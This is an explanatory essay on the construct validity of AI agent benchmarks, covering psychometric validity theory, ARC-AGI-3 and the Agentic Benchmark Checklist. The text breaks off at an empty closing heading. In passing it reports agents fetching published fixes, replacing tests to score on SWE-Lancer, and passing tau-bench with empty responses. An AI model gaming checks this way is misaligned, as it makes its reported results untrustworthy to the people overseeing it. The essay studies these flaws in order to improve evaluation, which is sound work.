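# Construct validity of agent benchmarks and what participants' unprompted judgments reveal about it

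## What does it mean for an agent benchmark to measure a capacity?

An agent benchmark is a set of tasks in which an AI system acts over several steps in an environment and receives a score for the result. The system might fix a software bug, rebook an airline passenger or build a program from its source code. In older, simpler tests of language models, the model answered a question in writing and a program compared the answer with a key. Two widely used agent benchmarks are SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks come from real bug reports in Python projects, and Terminal-Bench, whose tasks take place at a computer's command line.

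AI companies publish agent benchmark scores when they release a model, and customers use them to choose one. Few customers care about the tasks themselves. Someone who picks a model because it fixed most of a list of old bugs wants it to fix new ones in other projects, and takes the score as evidence that it has the general capacity to do so. This inference can be wrong, because an agent may pass without the capacity or fail despite having it.

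### The parts of an agent benchmark

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes a Terminal-Bench task as a folder that contains an instruction, an environment and a test script. The instruction states what the agent should achieve. The environment is the real or simulated computer system the agent works in. The agent's tools are the actions it can take there, such as running a command or searching the web. The test script is one kind of grader, a program, model or person that scores the agent's result. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its tools, memory, instructions and limits.

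Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes between the transcript and the outcome of an attempt, which matters for grading. The transcript is the full record of the attempt, including everything the agent wrote. The outcome is the state of the environment at the end. An agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database.

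A score depends on all of these parts together, so changing any one of them, such as the instruction, can change the score while the model stays the same. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adapted 48 tasks and added six versions of each in which the goal, the context or the constraints were ambiguous or missing. Five models in four harnesses attempted every version. When the goal was unclear or absent, the completion rate fell by 57.2 percentage points. Part of that drop comes from the scoring, because an agent that stopped to ask what the user wanted got no reply and its run counted as incomplete. When the constraints were unclear, agents finished almost as often as before, but compliance with those constraints fell by 73 percentage points. The graders still checked for constraints that the instruction had made ambiguous or left out.

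Less visible features of the environment also affect scores. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that, with the same model, harness and tasks, scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 differed by 6 points between the tightest and loosest limits on computing resources.

An agent can use its tools to look up the answer. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) at first gave agents web access on SWE-bench Verified. In 71% of the trials with DeepSeek and Qwen models, the agent fetched the published fix from GitHub, where the projects are hosted. Liu and Han discarded those runs and disabled the agents' network access.

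The size of the harness's effect is in dispute. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites scores of 45.9% and 55.4% for Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro under two harnesses. *When Agents Fail* (2026) finds that changing the harness can reverse the ranking of models within a benchmark. These differences are hard to interpret without knowing how much a score varies when the same setup is rerun. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified and found that single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run chosen.

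Liu and Han compared the effect of changing the harness with that kind of repetition. They ran seven models in three harnesses and repeated many of the combinations unchanged. On the 45 hardest tasks, the median share of tasks whose result flipped was 13%, both when the harness was swapped and when the same combination was rerun. No harness was best for every model. But some pairings did show a real effect. With one model, the OpenCode harness scored 8 to 9 points below both of the others on the larger task set. With another model, it scored 14 points above one of them on the hard tasks. So a harness can matter a good deal for a particular model, but a single pair of runs is poor evidence of how much.

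That leaves the grader. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) ran 2,160 episodes of tau2-bench, in which agents serve airline and retail customers, and graded each in several ways. The benchmark's own grader compares the final database with the correct one. A language model judge instead reads the transcript and decides whether the agent succeeded. In one episode, the agent cancelled a reservation against the airline's policy. The conversation ended politely and the judge passed the episode, but the database comparison failed it. Overall, the judge repeated its verdict 98.2% of the time but agreed with the benchmark's grader only 56.2% of the time. Disagreement alone does not show which grader is wrong, so Im also had two people label 120 episodes. They confirmed 11 in which the agent had made a forbidden change to the database, and the judge had passed at least 10 of them.

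Several parts of an evaluation can be at fault at once. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce the results of published research. A researcher at Anthropic then found a grader that rejected 96.12 because the expected answer was 96.124991…, some ambiguous instructions, and tasks that were impossible to reproduce exactly because they involved randomness. After repairs and a switch to a less restrictive harness, the same model scored 95%. We can't tell from the two scores how many of the 53 points came from each change.

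Terminal-Bench's version numbers reflect this dependence. If the instructions, tools, computing resources or set of tasks change, agents must be rerun. If only the grader changes, the old runs can be regraded, and if only the documentation changes, the old scores remain valid.

### Constructs, and an invented stockroom

Psychologists were inferring capacities from test scores long before AI researchers were, and the vocabulary for doing so comes from them. A construct is a capacity that a test is meant to measure but that nobody can observe directly. Anxiety, mathematical reasoning and skill at software engineering are all constructs. Construct validity has several competing definitions. A widely used one is the degree to which evidence and theory support interpreting a score as a measure of the construct.

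An invented example makes the terms concrete. Nobody has built this benchmark or run it.

An AI agent fills twenty orders in a simulated stockroom. Each order names a product and gives a two-digit label for its location. The instruction says that the first digit is the aisle and the second is the shelf. After the tenth order, the two digits swap meanings without notice. No label repeats a digit, so an agent that never adapts gets the first ten orders right and the last ten wrong. The agent can detect the change by scanning an item before shipping it, since the scan shows the product's name. The grader counts correct shipments and passes any run with at least 18, which allows two mistakes while the agent works out the new code.

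The construct here is noticing that a rule has changed. The unannounced change is the designed difficulty, the part meant to be hard because handling it requires the construct. Finding a shelf, scanning an item and sending a parcel should all be easy, or the score will also depend on how well the agent does those things.

Validity is a property of how a score is interpreted, not of the test itself. A pass in the stockroom might well support the claim that an agent notices changed labels in a simple simulation. It would only weakly support leaving the agent in charge of a real warehouse, which would require further evidence. Anyone who calls a benchmark valid therefore needs to specify what its score is supposed to show and for what purpose.

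### Too little of the construct, or too much of something else

A test has construct underrepresentation when it leaves out important parts of the construct. The stockroom test clearly has this weakness, because rules can change in many ways, including through prices, permissions or a customer's habits, and the test contains only one change to one code.

Real benchmarks for coding agents raise the same doubt on a larger scale. *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools* (Berndt, Ralph and colleagues, 2026) examines nine benchmarks that appear in the developers' reports on three recent models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. One of the nine, FrontierSWE, provided too little information for its construct to be analysed. Of the other eight, seven report a pass rate, the share of tasks in which the agent's solution met the acceptance criteria.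 A high pass rate on such tasks is evidence that an agent can turn a description into working code, but it does not establish that the agent can do other parts of software engineering, such as working out what users need, designing a system's architecture, reviewing other people's code or keeping an old system running. This objection applies to broad readings of the scores, and much less to the narrow conclusion that the agent can resolve issues like those in the test.

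Construct-irrelevant variance is the opposite fault, in which scores differ because of something other than the construct. The experiment on computing resources shows how this happens. Terminal-Bench 2.0 specifies the memory and processing power for each task, and Anthropic compared six settings, from strict enforcement of those amounts to no cap. Under strict enforcement, 5.8% of attempts failed because of infrastructure errors, often because a brief spike in memory use stopped the run. With three times the specified resources, the figure fell to 2.1%, but the change in success rates was within the noise because most of the crashed runs were already heading for failure.

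Beyond that point, success rose by almost 4 points while infrastructure errors fell by only another 1.6, because agents could now try approaches that only work with plenty of memory. For example, one task requires fitting a Bayesian network, a kind of statistical model. Some AI models begin by installing the usual large data-science packages, and under a tight limit they run out of memory before they start writing their solution. Others write the mathematics from scratch and stay within the limit.

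Whether that difference is irrelevant depends on the construct, so evaluators have to define the construct before they can separate relevant from irrelevant variance. If the benchmark is meant to measure solving problems at the command line, a memory limit that varies between testing companies is noise, and it can decide which agent ranks first when scores are close. If the construct also includes using resources economically, the limit should be part of the test and the same for everyone.

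Fixing one fault can also make the other worse. A designer who worries that the stockroom is too narrow a test might add impatient customers, damaged parcels and a clumsy ordering system. The test would then cover more of what a stockroom worker deals with, but agents could also fail it for more reasons unrelated to noticing a changed rule.

### Five sources of evidence

The main American guide to such questions is AERA's *Standards for Educational & Psychological Testing (2014 Edition)*, which the American Educational Research Association (AERA) publishes jointly with the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education. It sorts the evidence for a reading of a score by where the evidence comes from:

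- Test content: analysts or outside experts judge whether the tasks cover the construct and keep out what is foreign to it. For the stockroom, they might ask whether a swapped label code is a fair sample of the rule changes that matter.
- Response processes: researchers look at how test-takers reach their answers, to check that they use the construct. The log of the agent's scans and returned items would be evidence of this kind.
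- Internal structure: the pattern of results across the test's items should fit the theory behind it. If the change of code is what makes the task hard, errors should cluster just after the tenth order.
- Relations to other variables: scores should go with other measures of the same construct, and less closely with measures of different ones. Agents that do well in the stockroom should also tend to spot, say, a silent change in a file format.
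- Consequences of testing: people use a test because they expect some benefit from it, and they should check whether the benefit arrives and whether any harm traces back to a fault in the test. A firm might choose agents by their stockroom scores in order to ship fewer wrong parcels, and could then count the parcels.

The *Standards* treat these as five sources of evidence for a single judgment about validity, not five separate kinds of validity. Not every test needs all five. Which ones it needs depends on the claims that lead from its score to its conclusion, and good evidence for one claim does not make up for a lack of evidence for another.

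Suppose an agent finishes its twenty orders and, without being asked, adds to its closing message that the labels seemed to switch partway through and that working this out was the hard part. This remark is an unprompted judgment. It belongs with the evidence from response processes because it bears on how the participant, whether a person or an AI agent, arrived at its result. In a think-aloud study, by contrast, a researcher asks people to voice their thoughts as they work. The remark also differs from the opinion of an expert who reads the task and predicts where the trouble will lie, which counts as evidence about content, because the participant has done the task. The remark is still only a report about the process, though, and the scan log is a more direct trace of it.

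Padilla and Benítez (2014), in *Validity evidence based on response processes*, write that the edition of the *Standards* then current was the first to explicitly name response processes as a source of validity evidence, although interest in how people arrive at their answers goes back to the beginnings of validity theory. This evidence isn't always necessary when a test is meant to measure only whether a problem gets solved, since several routes to the solution may be equally good. In the stockroom example, however, the construct is noticing, which happens on the way to the result. An agent that shipped the right items without noticing the change would have passed without showing the construct.

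The same source of evidence applies to graders. A validator should check that a judge applies the criteria it is supposed to apply and does not respond to something else. Im's comparison with human labels is such a check, and the model judge did badly. It passed nearly all the forbidden changes even when given the policy document. The judge agreed with itself almost perfectly, which is evidence of reliability, the consistency of a measurement, but a measurement can be consistent and still measure the wrong thing.

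### What a review of 445 benchmarks found

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study so far of how much attention developers of language model benchmarks pay to construct validity. It started with 46,114 articles published from 2018 to 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and a small language model, GPT-4o mini, screened the titles and abstracts and left 522. Then 29 expert reviewers read those and kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For each article, a reviewer answered a fixed set of questions about the phenomenon (the study's word for the construct), the tasks, the scoring and the article's claims.

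Of the articles, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure. The reviewers judged 47.8% of the definitions to be contested, as with "harmlessness", which different researchers understand differently. In 61.2% of cases, the phenomenon combined several abilities. Fewer than one benchmark in ten used complete real-world tasks. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53.4% offered evidence that the benchmark validly measured its target.

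Another weakness was convenience sampling, which means choosing whichever of the possible tasks are easiest to obtain. In the results, 12.3% of benchmarks relied on it entirely and another 27.0% in part, though the paper's recommendations give 27.0% as if it were the total. Bean and colleagues illustrate the danger with AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to handle by hand, so a model's score on them is weak evidence of how well it handles large numbers.

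Some of these percentages are less reliable than they look. Two reviewers independently assessed 46 of the articles and agreed 68.1% of the time across all questions. They agreed on whether an article defined its phenomenon in 54% of cases, when answering yes or no at random would have produced 50% agreement. Their answers on sampling method overlapped by 38% on average. The broad finding that nearly every article had some weakness is more reliable than any single figure for definitions or sampling. If experts reading a paper cannot agree whether it defines its construct, the definition probably does little to clarify what is being measured.

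Bean and colleagues end with eight recommendations and a checklist. Benchmark developers should define the phenomenon, including what falls outside it, and measure as little else as possible, for instance by testing separately whether a model can produce the required answer format. They should choose tasks that represent the whole range of the phenomenon and disclose the limits of any older dataset they reuse. They should keep some questions secret to prepare for contamination, which occurs when test questions or close variants appear in a model's training data. They should report statistical uncertainty and study whether models' errors come from lacking the target ability, which supports the benchmark's validity, or from other causes, which weakens it. Finally, they should explain why the benchmark is valid, setting out each step from definition to claim.

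They use GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, as a worked example. They find it a generally valid measure of performance on school math, though scores have become somewhat inflated over the years, probably because of contamination. People go too far when they treat the scores as a measure of "logical reasoning", which the GSM8K paper also mentions, because the problems test it only in part.

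The review covers language-model benchmarks in general and excludes those that companies release without a conference paper, which is how several prominent agent benchmarks were released. For coding agents, Berndt and colleagues found that only two of eight benchmarks, DeepSWE and SWE-bench Multilingual, explicitly state the construct. For the other six, one member of the team inferred it from the tasks. The study is small, with eight benchmarks and one reader, and its figure is not comparable with the 78.2% in the larger review. Berndt and colleagues also did not audit any validation done by the benchmarks' developers. Of the seven benchmarks with enough data to check what they record about each task, only two record its difficulty.

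## How is the argument from score to capacity built?

Bean and colleagues want benchmark developers to set out every step from the definition of a construct to the claim about a model. Psychologists have argued since the 1950s about what those steps must establish, and three accounts of validity have had the most influence. On the nomological account, a test is valid to the extent that its scores behave as a theory of the construct predicts. On the causal account, a test is valid only if the construct exists and differences in it cause the differences in scores. On the argument-based account, people must have evidence for each inference that leads from the scores to their decisions.

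### A network of predictions

The nomological account comes from *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955), which was written for testers who have no definitive measure to check a test against. An employer who gives applicants a test with blocks only cares whether the scores predict good work, and can check that directly. A psychologist measuring a personality trait has no definitive measure to use, because a psychiatrist's rating of the patient may be no more accurate than the test.

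They proposed spelling out the theory around the construct as a nomological network, a system of laws that connect constructs with one another and with things people can observe. The laws may be statistical, and a young field may have only a few. But some must involve observations, or nothing could count against the theory.

In an invented example from Cronbach and Meehl, scores on test X correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. If X measures proneness to anxiety, scores should also correlate with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and with an existing anxiety scale, and they do (0.45 and 0.68). A rival explanation is that X measures academic ambition, and ambitious students sweat when they fail. Scores should then also be related to students' vocational aims. They are not, which makes the rival explanation much less plausible.

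To validate a benchmark this way, its developers would publish the theory, derive varied predictions from it, including predictions that some correlations will be absent, and show that the predictions hold. The result is a degree of validity, which the data can sometimes bound. Suppose creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Then at least 16% (0.40 squared) of the reliable variation in the creativity test's scores is unrelated to creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory task that partly reflects creativity, the share that does reflect creativity would lie between 36% (0.60 squared) and 84%, though the lower bound is tentative.

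A failed prediction is harder to interpret. The test may not measure the construct, the theory may be wrong, or the experiment may have been poor. A developer who wants to save a test can always blame the theory. Cronbach and Meehl allow this only if the developer then tests the revised theory on fresh data. Until then, nobody should base final decisions on the test.

Freiesleben (2026) argues in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* that this account suits language models best. He proposes that researchers write down the network before they build any benchmark. They would then make a benchmark for each narrow task in the network, combine the results into a score for the broader capacity, and check whether that score correlates with other capacities as the network predicts. If it doesn't, they would revise the benchmarks or the network.

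For reasoning, Freiesleben starts from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a widely used account of human cognitive abilities. In this theory, reasoning includes narrow skills such as continuing a number sequence, and it correlates with working memory. A model that scored very high on reasoning and very low on working memory would conflict with this network of relations. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first, because benchmark design is less mature than psychological testing.

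A theory of human abilities may not fit language models. Freiesleben accepts that the network may have to change, but he would start from the human network because people who read that a model can "reason" will take the word in its human sense. That is a good reason to use the word carefully, but a weaker one to expect the same correlations in models. If models combine strong reasoning with poor working memory, a network borrowed from psychology would make a sound benchmark look faulty.

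### A capacity that causes the score

Critics of the nomological account object that correlation isn't measurement. Stockroom scores might correlate with the price of the model, because expensive models tend to be better at most things, but they don't measure price. In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) therefore propose that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. In *Validity and Truth*, the same three psychologists put this more simply, saying that test X is valid for measuring attribute Y if and only if it is true that scores on X measure Y. On this view, evidence helps people find out whether a test is valid, but its validity doesn't depend on how much evidence they have.

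They also doubt that psychology has enough settled laws to fix the meaning of its terms. Freiesleben replies that psychologists struggle to test the same people on many constructs, whereas researchers can easily run another benchmark on the same model. This would supply more data but not a better theory of what the data should look like.

Under the causal account, a developer would have to show that changing the capacity changes the score. If researchers could impair only an agent's ability to notice changed rules, its results on the last ten stockroom orders should get worse.

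Even then, a causal claim about a group may not hold for each member. In *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, Borsboom and colleagues argue that standard measurement models support causal claims about differences between people, but that claims about what happens within one person require a model of that person's processes. Similarly, a comparison of forty agents might show that those better at noticing score higher without showing that any particular agent passed by noticing. To show that, researchers need evidence such as the log of that agent's scans.

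The main objection to applying the causal account to language models is that the attribute may not exist. Freiesleben finds it unclear what it would mean for a model to have reasoning rather than behave in ways that resemble it. Defenders can cite interpretability research, which looks for the mechanisms inside models, but he answers that its findings are mostly narrow, such as how a model represents the Golden Gate Bridge or performs addition. Defenders could also say that benchmarks don't measure any capacities in models, but he thinks this would give up a useful way of predicting what models do.

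His doubts apply most strongly to broad constructs. A specific mechanism is easier to imagine and look for when the construct is narrow, such as noticing that a label code has changed.

### An argument for a particular use

Samuel Messick (1989) and later Michael Kane shifted the focus of validity from the construct to the inferences people draw from scores. As Freiesleben describes their account, validity depends on whether evidence justifies a particular interpretation and use of a score. Messick counted the ethical consequences of using the test as part of validity. Kane (2013) developed the approach into an explicit argument, with each inference written out so that others can examine it. On this view, a benchmark is valid for a stated use when every inference leading to that use has enough support.

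Critics such as Borsboom object that this makes validity too broad. If harmful consequences count against validity, a company could make a perfectly accurate test invalid by misusing it. Freiesleben adds that the account offers little help in working out what the construct is. But Kane thought that inferences about theoretical constructs typically need a nomological network. The accounts can therefore be combined, with the network giving the construct a meaning, causal evidence (where researchers can get it) explaining the scores, and the argument connecting both to a use.

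In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) apply similar thinking to AI, starting with the claim someone wants to make. They ask whether the claim is about a criterion, which people can measure directly, or a construct. They also ask whether it is about the measured property or a different one, and whether it follows from the measurement directly or through a construct.

If a model solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, that is reasonable evidence for the criterion claim that it can answer textbook linear algebra questions, but much weaker evidence that it reasons about mathematics like a human expert. Salaudeen and colleagues require more evidence when the gap between measurement and claim is wider. They sort this evidence into five forms of validity: content, criterion, construct, external (whether results carry over to other settings) and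 consequential.

One advantage of their framework is that a benchmark can fail to measure "reasoning" and still support a narrower claim. Some users can do without the construct. A warehouse firm could check whether stockroom scores predict how many wrong parcels an agent ships, without settling whether the agent "notices" anything. But the prediction may not hold when the firm changes its products or software. Cronbach and Meehl made this point about counsellors, who need constructs with some generality because they have to forecast behaviour in situations no study has covered.

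### Kane's chain for an agent benchmark

Kane's argument has four main links. For an agent benchmark, they are:

- Grading, which leads from what the agent did to a score. The evidence should show that the grader applies the right rule accurately. A reference solution should pass, an agent that does nothing should fail, and people who check a sample of runs should agree with the grader. The CORE-Bench grader that rejected 96.12 broke this link.
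- Generalisation, which leads from this score to the score the agent would get on other tasks of the same kind. It needs a fair and large enough sample of tasks, repeated runs, and tasks the model has not met in training. The stockroom, with its single change of code, fails here.
- Extrapolation, which leads from tasks like those in the test to real use. Here the evidence has to come partly from outside the benchmark, for instance from a trial in a working warehouse.
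- Decision, which leads from expected performance to an action such as deploying the agent. It depends on what mistakes cost and what the alternatives are. An agent that sends one parcel in fifty to the wrong address might be acceptable for socks and not for medicines.

The claim that the agent has a capacity fits between generalisation and extrapolation, because it would explain why an agent that does well on the test should do well elsewhere. A nomological network, causal experiments and evidence about response processes are most useful at this step.

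### ARC-AGI-3 as a worked argument

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 small puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. At each turn the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and chooses an action, such as pressing one of a few keys or clicking on a cell. The player is not told the rules or how to win. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. The foundation published 25 games as a demonstration and kept 110 private, using 55 to test companies' models and 55 for its prize competition.

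The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), names four parts of the construct, which it calls agentic intelligence: exploration, modelling, goal-setting, and planning and execution. Exploration means getting information by acting, and modelling means turning observations into a picture of how the environment works. The games represent goal-setting least well. The paper defines goal-setting as identifying desirable future states without instructions, but the standard prompt tells the model that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win. The model has to discover a goal that a designer has already fixed, which is only part of deciding what to aim for.

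The score depends on efficiency. If a level takes the human baseline *h* actions and the agent *a* actions, the agent's score for that level is (*h*/*a*)², capped at 115%. Later levels carry more weight. In a five-level game, the weights are 1 to 5. Suppose the baseline is 10 actions on every level, and an agent takes 10, 10, 20 and 20 actions on the first four and fails the fifth. Its level scores are 1, 1, 0.25, 0.25 and 0, and its game score is (1 + 2 + 0.75 + 1) / 15, or about 32%. The total score is the average over all the games.

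#### Grading, novelty and prior knowledge

The grading link is strong. The game's own code decides whether a level is complete, so no judge has to interpret a transcript. Developers replay recorded wins and losses to confirm that the software reproduces them. They also run a random player on every game. It must not beat any level in runs of up to 50,000 steps, or any level after the opening tutorial in runs of 1,000,000 steps. Developers use another million-step sweep to look for crashes and other defects.

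These runs show that finishing a later level takes more than luck, but not that it takes understanding, because a program can search systematically. The two best entries in a 2025 preview competition did roughly that, trying as many actions as they could, and scored 12.58% and 6.71%.

The most important evidence for generalisation is that the private games are new to the models and deliberately unlike the public ones. The developers also checked pairs of games for novelty, judging a pair too similar if one program could solve both games and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined.

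This standard is lenient. If two games each need a 200-line solution, the pair fails only if a joint program has 200 lines or fewer. A joint program of 250 lines would pass, although the two solutions could then share 150 lines. The test detects near-duplicates, which supports treating the games as separate samples, but it allows substantial shared structure. All the games also come from one studio and use one interface, so a score generalises best to other games from that studio.

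Designers had to avoid letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". Players need only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the expectation that objects persist and can collide. These limits on prior knowledge make it less likely that a model wins by remembering facts. They also make it harder to extrapolate from its score to the work people give agents, most of which is full of language and specialist knowledge.

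#### What the human testing supports

Members of the public played candidate games without instructions in 90-minute sessions at a test centre in San Francisco. *ARC-AGI-3* reports 486 participants and 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. About ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them completed in full. So if an AI agent fails a game, it is not because the game is impossible or requires special training.

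The headline result in ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) was that humans score 100% and frontier AI 0.26%. The human score means that each game can be solved by some people, though a typical person would solve far fewer than all of them. The per-game counts in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* add up to 145 completions in 342 attempts (42%) on the public games, which are meant to be the easier ones. In one of these games only two of 12 people succeeded, and in another only two of 14.

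At launch, the baseline for efficiency was the second-best human on each level. The foundation later changed it to the median player, partly because one lucky early choice could set an unfair standard. But the median includes only people who completed the level, so an agent that matches it is as efficient as a typical successful player, which is a higher standard than matching a typical player.

#### Why count actions?

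Measuring efficiency by action count has much less support. The paper calls this choice an "opinionated decision". Efficiency could also mean using little time, computation or data, and the foundation uses the number of moves to represent all of these. Its reasons are that counting moves penalises blind trial and error and allows a direct comparison between people and machines. Neither reason shows that players who need fewer moves are better at learning. The paper also squares the ratio to penalise inefficient solutions more heavily, but it offers no evidence that squaring reflects a real difference in ability.

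People and models also play under different conditions. Participants earned $5 for each game they solved and had limited session time, so they had more reason to save time than moves. Some still restarted levels to finish them more efficiently. A model can reason for any length of time between moves, since reasoning doesn't count as an action.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, shows that a model can be more efficient than people in actions but far less efficient in money. The model used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. Its best run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, while the test centre's payments to human participants came to roughly $20 per game solved.

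#### Scores since launch

When ARC-AGI-3 came out, every leading model scored below 1%. The private games that the foundation uses to test companies' models are now close to saturated, at least in one kind of setup. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. A provider adapter instead uses the AI company's own software to preserve the model's reasoning between moves and compress long histories. The latest scores come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, and the mid-2026 scores come from The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

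| Model | Standard setup | Reasoning kept between moves |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own run) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not reported |

The difference between the columns matters for the construct. A person doesn't forget their reasoning after every click, so a setup that discards a model's reasoning may hide an ability to build up a picture of the game. But the adapters differ between companies, which makes scores harder to compare.

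François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, accepts general-purpose settings that are open to all of a company's customers but rejects harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark. *ARC-AGI-3* illustrates the problem with a harness that researchers at Duke University built around a few public games. With this harness, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The adapters, by contrast, work across games that the models have not seen.

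By contrast, the foundation's prize competition allows purpose-built systems. Tufa Labs won it with 72.56%. In June its leading entry was, according to ARC Prize, a small open model that treated each game as a coding problem and explored it by writing Python. Such a score reflects the designers' ingenuity as well as the model's abilities, so it isn't comparable with Fable 5.2's 81.2%.

#### From puzzle games to everything else

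The extrapolation link has almost no evidence behind it, and training may have weakened it further. The foundation believes that companies trained models, deliberately or not, on large numbers of puzzles resembling ARC-AGI-1 and 2, partly because a Gemini 3 reasoning trace used the puzzles' colour code unprompted. By Cronbach and Meehl's criterion for such cases, a test can still be a valid measure of intellectual functioning if coaching improves pupils' schoolwork as well as their scores, but it is a poor measure if coaching improves only their scores.

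The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports a comparison of this kind. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, and the model nearly quadrupled the previous record on that benchmark. It improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzles by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of one conventional puzzle before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. This pattern is consistent with training on similar puzzles, though the Witness results can't show what data Anthropic used, and one private benchmark is weak evidence.

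To extend its claim beyond puzzles, the foundation relies mostly on the resemblance between its games and other tasks. Faisal reports that its team points to AI's recent proofs about the Navier–Stokes equations and the Riemann hypothesis, which they say draw on the same planning, memory and exploration as the games. The models improved at both mathematics and the games during 2026, but they also improved at many other things. A direct test would check whether ARC-AGI-3 scores predict how quickly different models learn something new, such as an unfamiliar company's software, and whether they predict it better than an ordinary coding benchmark does.

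In the decision link, the foundation wants the official scores to help the public judge how close AI is to human-level general intelligence, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It took the low March scores as evidence of a gap. Now that GPT-6.2 Astra has reached 100%, the foundation is preparing ARC-AGI-4, which will test the invention of new ideas. Those two responses are consistent only if success on ARC-AGI-3 is necessary for general intelligence but not sufficient. A low score could then show that a model lacked something, provided the setup was fair, but a perfect score would not show whether the model can acquire the many skills the games don't test.

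## When does a pass fail to show the capacity?

An agent's pass is good evidence of a capacity only if agents without the capacity would usually fail. Those agents may pass if the task has a solution that doesn't require the capacity, or if the grader accepts something that isn't a solution. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives a condition that rules out each problem. Task validity holds when an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the target capacity. Outcome validity holds when the grader passes an attempt if and only if the agent has solved the task.

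The "only if" half of each condition rules out false passes, and the "if" half rules out undeserved failures. No realistic task fully meets the first condition, because every task also requires other skills, such as reading labels in the stockroom.

### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu and colleagues turned the two conditions into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which also covers how developers report their results. It has 43 items, according to ddkang's *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, a blog post about the project. The team applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks and gave each one a point for every item it satisfied. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in reporting. The project's website, *Establishing Best Practices for Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, shows full marks on both conditions only for Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges.

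The flaws in these counts differ widely in how much they affect scores. Grading faults in WebArena, which tests agents on websites, raised scores by at most 5.2 percentage points. KernelBench, which tests code for graphics processors, overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 points because its grader tried too few kinds of input. On SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, an agent could score 100% without doing any of the jobs, because it could replace the tests. That is the most a deliberate exploit could score, and ordinary agents may never have tried it.

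A weak grader can also pass a patch that contains an honest mistake. One SWE-bench task concerns seaborn, a Python library for drawing charts, which had trouble fitting a curve to data with missing values. The test deletes values from the same rows of the x and y columns. One agent's patch cleaned each column separately, which passed the test but produces an error when a value is missing from only one column. In earlier research that Zhu and colleagues cite, agents could pass about 5% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified without a correct patch, and 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions were wrong as a result. A few false passes can reorder agents whose scores are close.

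The best-known case is τ-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench. In 38% of its airline tasks and 6% of its retail tasks, the customer wants something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should refuse. The grader checks that the database has not changed, so an agent that returns an empty response passes every one of these tasks without looking up any rules.

Many real agents did worse. An agent built on GPT-4o scored 35% on the airline tasks. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), at least seven of 14 models scored below 38% on 50 airline tasks, including GPT-5 at its medium setting, with 30%. Unlike an agent that returns empty responses, these agents presumably had some knowledge of airline tickets, but they tried to help, so they could make mistakes on the impossible requests too.

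Zhu and colleagues' paper presents this as a failure of task validity, yet its scores give τ-bench full marks for task validity and half marks for outcome validity. The failure can be blamed on the task, because it requires no knowledge, or on the grader, because it counts silence as a refusal. A designer could fix it by pairing each impossible request with a near-identical one that the rules allow, and giving credit only for handling both correctly. An agent that did nothing would then score zero. Deleting the impossible requests would be a poor fix, because refusing them is part of the job.

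#### Repairs and retirements

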